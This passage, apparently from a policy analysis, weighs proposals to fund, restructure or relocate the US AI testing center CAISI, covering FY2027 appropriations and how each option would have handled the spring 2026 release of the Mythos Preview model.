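Taking CAISI out of NIST would remove a layer of management between the testers and the officials who make decisions. It would also give the center a leader with no other agency to run, unlike its acting director, who also heads NIST.

CAISI's testers benefit from NIST's reputation. In April 2026, House members asking for more money for NIST and CAISI called NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). Companies can show NIST their products without much fear because it writes standards and doesn't punish anyone. A separate CAISI that also licensed auditors would look more like a regulator, and developers might give it only what the law required.

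The draft's breadth makes it harder to fund a larger CAISI, because the draft would also override many state AI laws. Members who want the funding would have to take a position on one of the most divisive questions in American AI policy. The AI Security and Innovation Act does not address that question, which probably helped it win every vote in committee.

### The budget for 2027

Neither bill would appropriate money for CAISI. Its funding depends on the Commerce Department's annual appropriation, which for fiscal year 2027 was still unsettled in late November, almost two months after the fiscal year began.

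Published accounts put the president's request for CAISI at either $27 million or $28 million. NIST's budget office used the higher figure in June in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), which shows the center's budget growing from $11 million to $28 million. The lower figure probably comes from adding the same $17 million increase to the $10 million that Congress allowed for 2026.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would raise spending on AI from $56 million to $73 million, and the number of AI positions from 93 to 127. CAISI would get the whole increase, and the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at $45 million. The increase comes to about $470,000 for each new position, which should leave some money for computing and contracts.

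The request would shrink the rest of NIST, cutting its laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million and its biotechnology research by about a third. That could hurt CAISI's biology tests, since NIST's biologists are the nearest specialists CAISI can consult.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its version on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, slightly less than the president requested. Gates and Szakal list no separate House figure for CAISI. If CAISI got its full increase within that total, other laboratories would face a deeper cut.

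The Senate committee released its bill in mid-November. It would provide $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, compared with the $854 million the president requested, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That summary doesn't give a separate figure for CAISI either. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields in which the bill supports research at NIST and two other agencies.

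For CAISI, the wording of the final agreement will matter as much as NIST's total. In 2026, negotiators from both chambers gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. That wording set a maximum for CAISI but didn't guarantee it any minimum. If negotiators repeat it with a larger number, the Commerce Department could still decide to spend less on the center.

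The same budget would give much more to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which carried out the June export order. The bureau had $235 million for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The Senate bill would give it $414 million. That increase is more than ten times the one the president wants for CAISI. Most of the bureau's work is unrelated to AI models, but the department's power to restrict them would grow much faster than its ability to test them.

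A temporary funding law has kept agencies open since October and expires on December 11. As of November 19, negotiators had not agreed on the amounts or the conditions on how agencies must spend them, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. By then the administration was also asking for $50.1 billion for air traffic control. CAISI's $17 million is so small by comparison that nobody is likely to hold up a deal over it, but perhaps few will fight for it either.

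Temporary funding laws usually hold agencies to about the previous year's rate. If Congress extended this one for the full year, CAISI would have roughly $10 million plus the second half of its two-year loan, for a total of $15 million again, while developers would have released another year's worth of models for it to test.

The AI Security and Innovation Act must also become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026) names Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, as the expected leader of the House Science Committee. The unanimous vote in June suggests that a new version could pass the committee under either party.

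### A foundation, a laboratory and a national center

Some proposals would get around the limits on CAISI by creating a new institution. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would set up a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST's work. The National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have long had such foundations. One for NIST could pay for fellowships or shared test equipment without waiting for Congress to appropriate money, at little cost to taxpayers.

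Those most willing to pay for AI testing may also have the most to gain from a good result. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health stopped a $100 million study of moderate drinking after finding that its staff had sought money from the alcohol industry. Brewers and distillers had pledged about two-thirds of the cost through the agency's foundation. A NIST foundation could refuse gifts from AI developers, but it would then raise much less. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money, ABC News reports. An appropriation would provide that money without making the testers depend on the company.

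The National AI Laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would address staffing. As a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), it could pay researchers more than the civil service does and hire them faster. It could also recruit foreign citizens more easily for unclassified work, as Britain's institute does. The government would also have to pay the operator's overhead.

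NIST announced plans for a federally funded research and development center for cybersecurity in April 2013 and chose MITRE to run it in September 2014. A new laboratory that took as long to set up, and then had to hire staff and get them security clearances, might not test its first model for two years or more.

A well-paid laboratory could also weaken CAISI by hiring away its evaluators, who would be the easiest to recruit because they could do the same work for a higher salary. The government might then have better tests but fewer employees able to judge them. Letting staff move back and forth between the two could reduce this risk, though CAISI would still need enough money to keep a core team.

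The Federation of American Scientists has a separate plan for a national center, CAISI+. Its main advantage is that the director would have direct access to the president, which would be valuable when the testers know something the cabinet doesn't. The center would also need more staff than CAISI has, and they would have to be on call at all hours and cleared to handle intelligence.

A right to warn the president can also make a director more vulnerable. A director who calls an emergency meeting over a model that turns out to be harmless will lose credibility, and one who embarrasses a favored company may be fired. CAISI's directors have already had little job security. A fixed term, with dismissal only for serious misconduct, would offer some protection, though the Supreme Court has grown skeptical of such limits on a president's power to fire officials.

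### A home in Energy, State or Defense

Congress could also move CAISI to a department with more computing power and technical expertise. The Energy Department is the best technical fit. It runs 17 national laboratories with large computers, and its weapons scientists can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct. CAISI's staff could work with them every day without having to arrange each project between departments.

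But the Energy Department also promotes AI. Its Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up scientific research, with help from many of the companies whose models CAISI tests. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress to fund it. A testing center there could have to compete for money with a much larger program and criticize that program's partners. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

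The State Department would be the best place to negotiate shared tests with Britain or limits on dangerous models with China. Its diplomats would have more to offer if they could share American test results. But the department has few engineers and no supercomputers, so moving CAISI there would require building a technical organization almost from nothing. Diplomats can also use CAISI's findings without employing its staff. Even without the move, the AI Security and Innovation Act would let the center collaborate and exchange staff with institutes in friendly countries.

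The Defense Department has money, secure facilities and, in the National Security Agency, some of the government's best hackers. Moving CAISI there would end the division of work that Trump's June order created. It would also put a body that relies on developers' consent inside a department that was fighting one of those developers in court. Biology and consumer fraud would get less attention. Because the National Security Agency collects foreign intelligence, it also has a reason to keep some software flaws for its own use when a civilian tester would want the maker to fix them.

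The administration has meanwhile chosen an informal version of relocation by having three CAISI officials report to White House aides, as Reuters described in October. This costs almost nothing and needs no vote in Congress. But it doesn't give CAISI staff or protection, and the next president could reverse it as easily.

### Spring 2026 under each proposal

The proposals look different when applied to the April 2026 release of Mythos Preview. The government was poorly prepared for that release. CISA waited two months for full access, and other agencies got no guidance.

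If the AI Security and Innovation Act had been law, CAISI's director would have had a right to join the White House's task force. But CAISI changed directors that month, so the new director would have barely started. CAISI could have passed its findings to CISA, because its duties under the bill include helping agencies and companies exchange information about risks. It could not have supplied the model itself or overruled the president's instruction to stop using Anthropic's products.

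The bill might have made more difference in June, though not entirely in the testers' favor. Officials issued the export order without an interagency review, so the director's right to take part in such reviews might have had no effect. The bill would also ban using what developers tell CAISI to regulate them. If the order rested on a CAISI evaluation, as Kessler's testimony suggested, and Anthropic had supplied the access or data for that evaluation, the company could have argued in court that the ban made the order illegal. The bill leaves open whether a test result counts as information "provided" by a developer.

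A larger budget would have helped most in the year before April. With $27 million, CAISI could have hired more people to measure how quickly models were improving at hacking. With $100 million, it could also have worked with CISA on a plan for telling hospitals and water companies about software flaws. Neither sum would have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The audits proposed in the Great American AI Act would probably have changed little in April, because Anthropic withheld the model from the public without being told to. They might not have prevented the trouble in June either, because an auditor would have needed to find the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers discovered and then persuade officials that it was either serious or harmless.

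CAISI+ is the proposal that would most plausibly have improved preparation, because its director could have shown the president the early warnings about AI hacking, with test results to support them. The president might still not have acted, since the administration was cutting CISA's workforce in the same period. The power to convene officials would have added little after Anthropic's announcement, because senior officials were already alarmed.

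If a National AI Laboratory had already existed, it could have lent engineers to CISA to confirm the flaws Mythos reported, though as a federal contractor it might have had trouble using an Anthropic product. A NIST foundation could have paid for a few more fellows at CAISI beforehand, but it would have had no part in deciding who got the model.

Moving the testers to the Defense Department would have changed more than the other possible moves. Inside the National Security Agency, they would have shared its early access to the model, but CISA belongs to a different department and could still have had to wait for it. The Energy Department's laboratories could have supplied more computing power and staff with security clearances, and the State Department could have coordinated warnings to allies, but neither department would have had the authority to get the model to CISA.

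To shorten that wait, the government needed a rule, settled in advance, on which agencies receive a dangerous model first and whether a contract dispute with its developer can delay their access. The AI Security and Innovation Act contains no such rule, and more funding for CAISI would not create one.
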